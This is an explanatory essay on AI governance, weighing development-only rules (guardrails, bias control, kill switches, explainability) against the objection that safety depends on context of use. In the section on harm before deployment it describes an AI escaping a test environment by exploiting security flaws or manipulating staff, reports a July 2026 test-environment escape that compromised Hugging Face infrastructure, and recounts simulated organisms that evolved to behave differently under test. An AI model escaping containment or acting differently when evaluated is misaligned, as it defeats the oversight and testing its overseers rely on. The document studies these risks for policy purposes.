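# Governing AI through responsible development alone: guardrails, bias control, kill switches, explainability and the objection from context of use

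## Models, systems and uses: where AI rules can apply

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Rules can apply at several points. A government can tell a company how to train an AI model, tell a software firm which safeguards its product needs, or tell a hospital what it may use that product for. Much of the disagreement in AI policy is about which of these points matters.

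The development-only position is that if companies have to build their AI models responsibly, nobody needs separate rules for how others use them. It relies mainly on four measures: built-in guardrails, bias control, a kill switch and explainability. The use-only position is the reverse, that the law should govern what people do with AI but not its development. The main argument against the development-only position, the context objection, is that nobody can define what makes an AI system safe, or check that it is safe, without knowing who will use it, where and for what purpose.

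### One model, three uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose. A retailer uses it to write marketing emails. An employer uses it to sort job applications, through a filter bought from a recruitment-software firm. A hospital uses it in an advice service that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The example is invented, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the same stages for real models.

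The developer's staff and data workers start by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful content. They can choose what to exclude from the training data, such as passages that contain dangerous knowledge, and add languages or topics that the raw collection lacks. They know the collection only in outline, because it is too large for anyone to read, and they do not yet know that a hospital will be a customer.

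Pre-training, the long first stage of training, comes next. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, called weights. As Howard (2024) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a computer runs an example through the weights, compares the output with a target (for a language model, usually the next word) and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can choose the data, the design of the network and the length of the run, but cannot write a rule into the weights by hand the way a programmer writes a line of code. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues report, so most organisations that want AI are customers of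 the few that can pay to develop it.

The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, the developer refines it by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer, and rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. The developer alternates these techniques with tests until the results meet its specification. By then the developer knows more about the model than anyone else does, including what went into it, how it scored, which failures turned up and how staff responded. But the test results cover only the situations that somebody thought to test.

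People can use a model only after someone joins it to other software to make a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The developer can build such a system itself. It can also sell access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

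All three customers in the running example belong at this level. The retailer writes standing instructions about tone and connects the model to its customer list. The recruitment-software firm connects it to a database of applications, and the employer sets the score below which no human reads an application. The hospital links it to its own medical guidelines and decides when the service must hand a patient over to a nurse. These organisations know who the outputs affect, what happens after an output and whether anyone checks it first. They can change the instructions, the data sources and the human checks, but they usually cannot change, or even inspect, the training data. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a study of how to automate compliance with European AI law, makes this point about deploying organisations, which depend largely on documentation from the model's supplier. They also cannot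 examine the model as they would one of their own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how this limited access makes it harder for the firm at the end of the chain to explain its own product's predictions.

After launch, knowledge about the system remains divided between the developer and the hospital. A developer that sells access can watch patterns of requests across its customers, gather feedback and update the model, while the hospital can find out what happened to the patients. The stages also repeat, because what is learned in use informs further training. They start earlier and end later than described so far. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a standard from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the life of an AI system begin with planning and design and end with retirement.

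### Model, system and context of use

Companies often say "model" when they mean the whole system, and legal texts are not much more precise. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system". Its own definitions are deliberately narrow. A model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, which is the exact specification of how a computer combines those weights with an input. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the settings and extra components that connect them. Under these definitions, a model by itself neither receives anything from the world nor affects it.

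Sun and colleagues decide whether something belongs to the model by asking whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. In the hospital's service, the weights meet this test. The standing instructions do not, and neither does the database of guidelines, because it holds text that the software looks up while running. A small trained add-on that adapts the weights to medical language counts as part of the model, since it alters the model's calculations and does nothing on its own. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden words is plainly outside the model, but many filters are themselves trained networks, and it is unclear under this test whether those belong to the model. In discussing European law, Sun and colleagues treat added filters as parts of the system, even if the developer sells the bundle as "a model".

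Courts and regulators have had to distinguish between models and systems. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the makers of the system rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the output. Italy's data protection authority faced a problem with the model itself in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but may have left the data embedded in the model.

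Context of use covers who uses a system, on whom, for what task, in which surroundings and with which other safeguards. The hospital could run its advice service with the same model and system at a staffed desk, where a nurse reads every answer before the patient does, or on patients' phones at three in the morning. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST published and is now revising, tells organisations to balance properties of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and privacy, according to the context of use. It also warns that a developer and a deployer may see these properties differently in the same system.

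### Developers, deployers and the blur between them

A developer is the organisation that trains a model, and a deployer is the one that puts a system to work for a particular purpose. The recruitment-software firm in the running example fits neither role neatly, because it neither trained the model nor hires anyone with it. The EU's AI Act has a separate role for such firms, the system provider, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out. An organisation can also move between roles or hold two at once.

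Customers most often take on a developer's role by fine-tuning a model. If the recruitment firm trains the model further on an employer's past hiring decisions, it changes the weights and so does some of the developer's work. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that whether a customer counts as a developer should depend on how its changes affect risk. A customer that removes safety layers, or makes discrimination more likely by fine-tuning on a biased dataset, should count as a developer, while one that does routine fine-tuning should not. They acknowledge that every customer would have to run tests to find out whether it counts, and that smaller firms may struggle with the cost.

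A spending threshold is easier to apply. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have treated anyone who spent more than 10 million dollars on fine-tuning as a developer. But fine-tuning that costs little can still change a model substantially. Howard compares Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model, with Dolphin, a version that others fine-tuned in roughly 0.03% of the original training time. Qwen's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang was that they were a lie, while Dolphin's answer gave an estimate of one million or more people detained. The original developers did not choose Dolphin's answer, even though they had done nearly all of the training.

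When a developer uses a model inside its own company, there is no handover to another organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and some have permissions that no outside customer would get, such as launching training runs. Outsiders have little information about these systems because there are no customer complaints or press reviews. The tasks can still be ordinary. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) mentions human resources and legal departments alongside research, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Opus models appear to have been used internally before their public release. The developer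 in the running example could therefore screen its own job applicants with a model that it has not yet offered to anyone. That is already deployment, but a rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would not cover it.

A developer's control over a model also depends on how the model reaches its users. Howard separates release, which is handing over a model's weights and code, from deployment, which is building and running a system that uses them. The retailer buys access to a service, while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, where it can log requests, tighten a filter, withdraw an old version or cut the retailer off. Suppose the developer also publishes the weights, making this an open-weight model, and the hospital downloads a copy so that patients' questions never leave the building. The hospital gains control over its data, but the developer loses nearly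 all control over that copy. It cannot see how the hospital uses the model or force an update, and anyone else with a copy can fine-tune it too. Howard stresses that no technical means can confine the weights to a chosen group once they are public.

### The four measures

A guardrail is a safeguard that makes a model, or the software around it, refuse, limit or block certain outputs or actions. Developers train some guardrails into the model's weights, so that it declines harmful requests, and add others as filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

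Bias control means measuring and reducing unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, such as older and younger applicants in the hiring filter. NIST traces bias to institutions and society, to data and calculation, and to how people interpret a system's output. Bias from any of these sources can arise without intent to discriminate.

A kill switch slows, suspends or shuts down a running AI system. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to do this, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

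Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output, such as why the filter rejected a particular applicant. NIST divides this into a narrower "explainability", which concerns how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability", which concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

### Necessary, sufficient, or the only rules

People who argue for development rules often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that such rules are necessary, meaning that without them some serious harms would not be prevented. The second is that they are sufficient, meaning that good development rules make separate deployment rules unnecessary. The third is that they should be the only rules, which is advice to lawmakers and depends partly on what rules for deployers would cost.

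It is easy to confuse the claims that development rules are necessary, that they are sufficient, and that they should be the only rules. Someone can think it necessary to regulate training and still want employment law to bind an employer who uses a hiring filter. A legislature that considered development rules sufficient might still keep a few deployment rules as an inexpensive backstop. Someone could also want development rules alone while admitting that they are insufficient, if they believed that policing every retailer and hospital would cost more than the harm it prevented.

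The use-only position denies that development rules are necessary. The dispute over the development-only position is about whether those rules are sufficient and whether they should stand alone. Sufficiency can be tested with a model whose developer has done everything that good development rules require. If using that model in the email tool, the hiring filter and the hospital service causes serious harms that only the retailer, the employer or the hospital could have prevented, development rules are not sufficient. They should then stand alone only if rules for those organisations would do too little good to justify the burden they impose.

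## The case for governing development alone

Most people whose arguments support governing development alone do not hold that position. They want binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, usually alongside other rules. Their arguments still need to be considered separately from one another, because they rest on different premises and some come much closer than others to showing that development rules are sufficient or should be the only rules.

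*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, brought several of these arguments together. At the time, most proposed AI rules dealt with sensitive settings such as policing and critical infrastructure. The paper treated such rules as valuable but incomplete. A highly capable general-purpose model may have a dangerous ability that nobody planned or noticed, its safeguards may fail, and it may spread to people no regulator can reach, whom rules for known users in a few sectors would miss. The paper therefore proposed safety standards for developers, reporting duties, and possibly licences to deploy or even to develop the riskiest models. It also said that such regulation should "only be one part of a broader policy portfolio".

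### Few developers, many deployers

A regulator with limited staff can closely inspect the few companies that train leading models, but not the millions of organisations that could use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation for a "handful of companies" in its 2024 manifesto, and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants a Labour government to keep that promise. Anthropic, one of those companies, proposes a similar limit. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would place legal duties only on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only where the developer earns over $500 million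 from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

The number of companies is small only at the frontier, and only for a time. Anderljung and colleagues list cases of one organisation matching another's model. DeepMind had a stronger language model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and outside researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Having few companies to supervise does not guarantee good supervision. Under the US framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the government's evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

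On its own, this argument shows that development rules are relatively easy to enforce. Anderljung and colleagues add that criminals and hostile governments will not obey deployment rules, which turns it into an argument that development rules are necessary. It has little bearing on deployers who would obey deployment rules, such as the employer and the hospital in the running example.

### One repair for every customer

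Suppose the model behind the hospital's advice service confuses two medicines with similar names. The developer can correct the model once, and every customer that uses it through the API gets the correction. If the developer doesn't, each hospital has to find the fault and work around it without access to the training data. The argument assumes that the fault lies in the model, that the developer can find it, and that the correction reaches the copies people are using. The last assumption fails for open-weight models.

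*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes "model-centric governance" but describes its appeal fairly. According to the essay, supporters believe that action during training and release can reduce the risks of many later uses, especially misuse. Some also argue that certain outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most efficiently.

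That last claim comes closest to showing that governing development is enough. For example, the Knight essay agrees that a fake sexual image of a real, identifiable person, made without consent, is itself the harm, and that developers have the technical means to prevent it. If they always succeeded, it would not matter who the customer was. But the essay also says that developers need help from groups representing victims to define what to block. Users can also switch to a model without the safeguard, and filters on a model don't stop people from circulating real images without consent. US law requires websites to remove both kinds of image when a victim notifies them.

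Developers' knowledge has limits too. Customers can add abilities after release by fine-tuning a model, connecting it to tools or finding better ways to prompt it, as Anderljung and colleagues show. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. So the argument makes a good case that developers must repair faults their customers cannot reach, both before and after release, but it does not show that they will find every fault.

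### The cheapest party to prevent the harm

One view in law and economics is that when several parties could have prevented an accident, the duty to prevent it should fall on whoever could have done so at the lowest cost. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies this view to AI developers and defends holding manufacturers liable even for misuse of their products. It responds to a commenter who called such liability an absurd overreach that ignores buyers' agency.

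Of the six arguments, this one has the form best suited to making one party solely responsible. If one party can always prevent harm most cheaply, giving anyone else the same duty wastes money. But the principle does not determine who that party is. In a reply to *Principles For Product Liability*, a reader accepts the principle and expects that party to be sometimes the manufacturer but more often the victim, who is closer to the harm. The reader would still make sellers of exceptionally dangerous products vet their customers and insure against the damage.

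In the running example, which party can prevent a harm most cheaply depends on the harm. The developer can stop the model from helping with a biological weapon at less cost than if the retailer, the employer and the hospital each built a filter. The employer can most cheaply stop the hiring system from discarding good applicants unread, by lowering the cut-off score or having someone read a sample of the rejections. Sometimes a party earlier in the supply chain than the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Knight essay suggests that the firms that compile training datasets are better placed than model developers to remove abusive images, since one cleaned dataset serves every model trained on it.

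The principle therefore supports developer duties for some harms and deployer duties for others. It would support governing development alone only if developers could prevent every serious harm more cheaply than anyone else. Even lawyers who treat AI as a product do not usually propose regulating only its design. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, recommends combining close review before sale with lawsuits after harm, as the United States does for medicines and medical devices.

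### Releases that nobody can undo

Once strangers have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them the way a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes. Running a model also costs far less than training one, so, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than could have built it.

Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for under $600. They took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. Anderljung and colleagues regard open release as a public good in many cases. For the most capable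 models, they suggest something like what security researchers do when they keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it.

This is a strong argument that rules on development are necessary. If a harm is severe and irreversible, and the people who would cause it are beyond the reach of the law, a rule has to take effect before release to do any good. It is also an argument against relying on those rules alone, because once a dangerous model gets past the check, the developer has no second chance and any remaining protection has to come from elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Anthropic (2026) gives half of its Advanced AI Framework, the full version of its June proposals, to measures of this kind, including early-warning systems for outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment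 and replacement of old software in critical infrastructure.

### Freedom for users

Compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the business. A small retailer that wants help with marketing emails may give up on AI if it first has to commission a risk assessment, while a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for one. If much of the benefit of AI comes from wide adoption, it makes sense to put the duties on developers rather than users. Anthropic's thresholds would do this, since none of the three customers in the running example would come near them.

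Making rules one product at a time may also produce poor rules. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that the abilities behind useful and harmful features are hard to separate. Each affected field will see only its own part of the technology and lobby for its own restriction, probably producing a patchwork of restrictions.

Unlike the others, this argument bears directly on whether to govern development alone, because it compares the burden of deployment rules with the harms they would prevent. The balance will differ between marketing emails and medical advice, so the argument supports exempting low-risk uses more readily than exempting all uses. Anthropic does not conclude that all uses should be exempt. It would leave US states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and other matters outside the specific safety functions that a federal law covered.

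Rules for developers also restrict users. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every attempt to block bad uses also hinders good ones. A model that refuses all questions about poisons is less useful to a hospital treating a poisoned child. The Knight essay reports that critics of model-centred rules use the freedom argument against them, saying that constraints on models hold back productive applications while preventing little harm.

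### Harm before anyone deploys the model

The remaining argument is that an AI could do damage before it is deployed, contrary to what many rules assume. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, describes a common type of proposal in which a company builds an AI, evaluates it, and then either deploys it or sends it back for more work. This treats AI like a car, which is no danger to the public until it is on the road. Korzekwa thinks an advanced AI could get out of its test environment and do damage during development, by exploiting a security flaw or manipulating a member of staff. This became less speculative in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that month and compromised part of the infrastructure of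 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

A dangerous model can also leave its developer's control without acting on its own. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that thieves could steal a model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to deploy, or that staff could release it by accident. The centre, a European think tank, calls testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient". It wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, demand safety guarantees before development starts, and cooperate internationally so that competition does not push companies to neglect safety. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 *UK AI Safety Summit* recommendations likewise asked for laws requiring companies to prove their experiments safe before developing advanced systems.

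Anderljung and colleagues note that some rules already work this way. In the United States, experimental aircraft need special certification before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. A licence to develop a frontier model could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

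If harm can happen before deployment, rules triggered by deployment come too late to prevent it, so rules on development are necessary for this class of harm, whatever else the law requires. But Korzekwa also rejects the product-safety approach because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a finished AI, and that undermines the claim that rules on development are sufficient.

In one of Korzekwa's examples, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in a simulation from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and stopped copying themselves there. If a far more capable system can do something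 similar, its developer could follow every testing rule and still release something dangerous. Korzekwa thinks rules modelled on product safety may still be useful in combination with others.

### How close Amodei comes to sufficiency

Amodei makes one of the strongest claims by a prominent industry figure for what careful development can achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back. Amodei concludes that the right choices can make the risks very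 small.

The essay outlines five elements for US legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
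- Outside evaluators would work within the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These rules all apply to developers, and they go further than Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block dangerous deployments but not training. Amodei also says no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could endanger the public.

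This comes close to claiming that governing development is sufficient, but only for catastrophic risks, and Amodei does not claim that it should be the only form of governance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued, with liability based on fault.

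Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, thinks Amodei asserts rather than argues that competent, moderately cautious development will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects to Amodei's optimism on different grounds. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so rules for American developers would probably not be enough without an international agreement. Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says domestic rules would be enough. Amodei's earlier three-step plan included coordination with China.

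### Who holds the exclusive claim

Campaigners sometimes sound as if they hold the full development-only position. More than 100 British parliamentarians have backed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI that the UK "can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" through binding regulation of the most powerful systems. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes it in support of new legislation. Read literally, the statement means that such regulation is sufficient. But because it is a one-sentence appeal for a bill, it is better evidence that the signatories think the regulation is necessary than that they think it is sufficient.

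The Centre for Future Generations uses similar language in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, which says that appropriate regulation of foundation models "ensures" that digital spaces are designed to be safe. Yet the centre's *AI governance challenges part 2* says that safety evaluations and specialised training methods are not enough. Ritchie's title names the model as the place to regulate, but the Labour pledge Ritchie defends covers the safe "development and use" of models. Another Lawfare article calls for regulating the development, deployment and use of AI together, as governments do with most safety-critical technologies.

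It is hard to find anyone who seriously argues that deployers should have no duties at all. The idea of governing development alone appears more often as a description of where policy is heading. The Knight essay says that policy debates increasingly assume that the capabilities of a few models are the only, or at least the most significant, route to harm. This is a criticism of emphasis, based mostly on what governments' AI safety institutes choose to test. Someone can deserve it and still believe that hospitals and employers should have to follow rules when they use AI.

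A more defensible version of the position is that developers need new AI laws but deployers do not, because employment law, medical negligence and consumer protection already cover what deployers do. This would spare the retailer a new compliance regime and still let a rejected applicant sue the employer. But it relies on existing rules about use to deal with harms that development rules miss. It is therefore an argument against adding new deployment rules, and anyone who makes it has to accept that development rules are insufficient.

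### Why the four measures appeal to policymakers

Guardrails, bias control, kill switches and explainability suit the way legislatures work. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes how lawmakers in the United States and the European Union turned to risk regulation, partly because AI's harms arguably fit poorly with traditional lawsuits. Risk regulation needs steps that a company can take before anyone is hurt. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists typical steps for frontier developers, beginning with risk assessments and certain safety and security measures. The four measures fit easily into such a list, since a legislator can give each one its own clause and make the developer responsible for it.

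Each measure also seems to give inspectors something to check. They can count how many harmful requests a model refuses, compare its error rates for older and younger applicants, or order a shutdown drill. Explainability is harder to score, but the developer can at least provide documentation. By contrast, checking how thousands of hospitals use a model would require inspectors who understand medicine and can visit the wards.

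The Knight essay adds that technical measures suit the companies because engineers can work on them as part of their ordinary jobs. Public agencies have borrowed the companies' methods. When the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, they relied mainly on benchmarks already standard in the industry.

The essay compares this with what happened after Hurricane Katrina. The broken levee drew most of the attention, and the response was a $14.5 billion flood control system. Yet weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, the essay argues that model evaluations and mitigations are necessary but rarely reduce the wide range of harms to which models contribute.

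## The objection that safety depends on the context of use

A developer can build guardrails, measure bias, prepare a kill switch and document how a model works before knowing who its customers will be. The context objection is that nobody can judge at that stage whether those measures are enough. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in a newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) highlighted the essay's central comparison, that trying to make a model that people can't misuse is like trying to make a computer that they can't use for bad things.

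### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The argument is that whether an answer will do harm often depends on who is asking and what they will do with it, and an adversary can leave both out of the request. If a harmful request then reads the same as an innocent one, the model has to either answer both, which permits the misuse, or refuse both, which blocks honest work. Better training doesn't help, because the model lacks information that isn't in the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem, in which the model helps an attacker while following its own rules, from jailbreaks, which get a model to break them. They think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks.

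Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. The text can be an ordinary office email that warns of a close project deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A model can be sure of not writing phishing emails only if it refuses to write any emails, and then the retailer in the running example loses its marketing tool. They would put the main defence where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

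The same is true of biology. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spread the result. Most of the questions this raises are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also break a question that any model would refuse into a series of questions like this one.

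In their biology example, Narayanan and Kapoor played down the danger of models explaining how to create pathogens, because that information was already on the internet. Wybitul cites a later study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. Such models are more useful to attackers than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed. They are also more useful to real virologists, so it is still difficult to tell attackers and virologists apart.

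The problem also arises with homework, where no malice is involved. A request for a short essay on the causes of the First World War may come from a student who is cheating or from a teacher preparing a sample answer, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse, a narrower scope than its title suggests. They think the argument also applies, less strongly, to many cases of bias, accidents and other failures, but they do not develop this claim. They exclude cases where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice, and agree that studying the model makes sense there. The essay's argument therefore does not cover a wrong answer about medicines from the hospital's advice service.

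Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some kinds of misuse are exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. A developer can block those images only by making the model refuse all intimate images. Many developers accept this, since it inconveniences users much less than a refusal to write emails would. The Knight essay is therefore right that developers have the technical means to prevent such images, but those means also block images that everyone involved has agreed to.

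### An older idea from safety engineering

For the employer and the hospital, accidents and unfairness are greater risks than misuse. On those harms, the objection draws on several decades of work on aircraft, chemical plants and other systems that software helps to control. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) explains that technical failures rarely come from a single broken part, and more often come from several incidents and unintended interactions among parts.

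*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of its cases is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway, killing the Tesla's driver. American investigators found that nobody had designed the control system to identify a crossing lorry, and that it could not do so. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. A search for a broken component would have missed most of these problems, but Tesla could have changed the design, for example by restricting where Autopilot would switch on. Designers are therefore still responsible under Leveson's principle, which requires them to judge a design together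 with the way people will use it.

Engineers call safety an emergent property. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines an emergent property as one that people can describe simply for a whole system, but only with difficulty or at needless length for its parts. On that definition, a statement about a model's safety can still be meaningful, but it needs a long list of conditions about everything around the model.

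*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the equivalent mistake for fairness, the "framing trap" of leaving out part of the system in which fairness matters. One of its examples is software that gives judges a risk score for each defendant awaiting trial. The software's maker might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some percentage if courts use certain thresholds, but judges follow the scores only some of the time. Suppose the software recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and judges detain everyone else. If judges overrule 10% of the release recommendations for group A and 30% for group B, they release 54% of A and 42% of B, a gap of 12 percentage points that was absent from the software's recommendations.

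*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) builds on this objection by proposing that regulators also examine the incentives, competence and accountability of the institutions that deploy AI. One of its examples, a hiring tool that marked candidates down for having attended women's colleges, supports the objection less than it appears to, because the tool had learned to do this from past hiring decisions and a developer could have found the bias by testing. The objection is more convincing for failures that would remain after such tests.

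McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare two traditions of safety work in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Developers of leading models practise what the paper calls upstream safety, which examines what a model can do in general, such as help to make a weapon or escape human control. Traditional engineers practise downstream safety, which starts from a particular place and the harms possible there. The same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home and a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, so the most important protection may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before anyone goes near it.

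McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two traditions rather than replace one with the other. Upstream tests could identify ways a model tends to fail, and downstream engineers could work out what each failure would do in a hospital or on a ship.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that what AI companies call safety is really security. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values. Under their safety frameworks, the companies instead check whether a model stays within limits they wrote themselves. Singhal is right about who sets the limits, but this does not show that the limits fail to reduce harm, and Singhal grants that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risks. Under the same standard, designers are also expected to anticipate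 reasonably foreseeable misuse, so developers who follow it cannot leave the context of use to their customers.

### What a sufficient test would have to do

A little notation makes the dispute more precise. Let *d* be a design, meaning the model and everything the developer builds into it. Let *c* be a context of use, and let *H(d, c)* be the harm to expect when people use *d* in *c*, beyond what would have happened without it. Let *t* be the most harm that society will tolerate. A development rule applies a test that examines *d* and nothing else. Such rules are sufficient if:

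*d* passes the test ⟹ *H(d, c)* ≤ *t* for every context *c* that can occur.

A test that fails every model meets this condition trivially, so the development-only position also needs some useful models to pass, though it does not need perfection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) says there is no foolproof way to keep people from using AI models for harmful tasks. That is probably true, but no rule for hospitals or employers is foolproof either.

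The context objection is that for many designs *H* is below *t* in one context and above it in another. The test gives each design a single result. If such a design passes, people in the dangerous context are harmed, and if it fails, people in the safe context lose a useful product.

There is evidence that the same model's safety can vary widely with its context of use. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models as email assistants facing phishing, using ten different sets of standing instructions. One model let through between under 1% and 97% of the phishing emails, depending on the instructions, which deployers usually write. Most safety tests miss such differences because, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes, they examine isolated prompts and responses.

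The condition can still hold in some cases, such as when a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a small translation model can't help with a cyberattack, it can't help in any context, and its developer may be able to show this. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong argument of this kind for a general-purpose model without understanding its weights, and even simple models have millions of them. Customers can also add abilities after release, so a test for a missing capability has to allow for the best tools and fine-tuning they might use.

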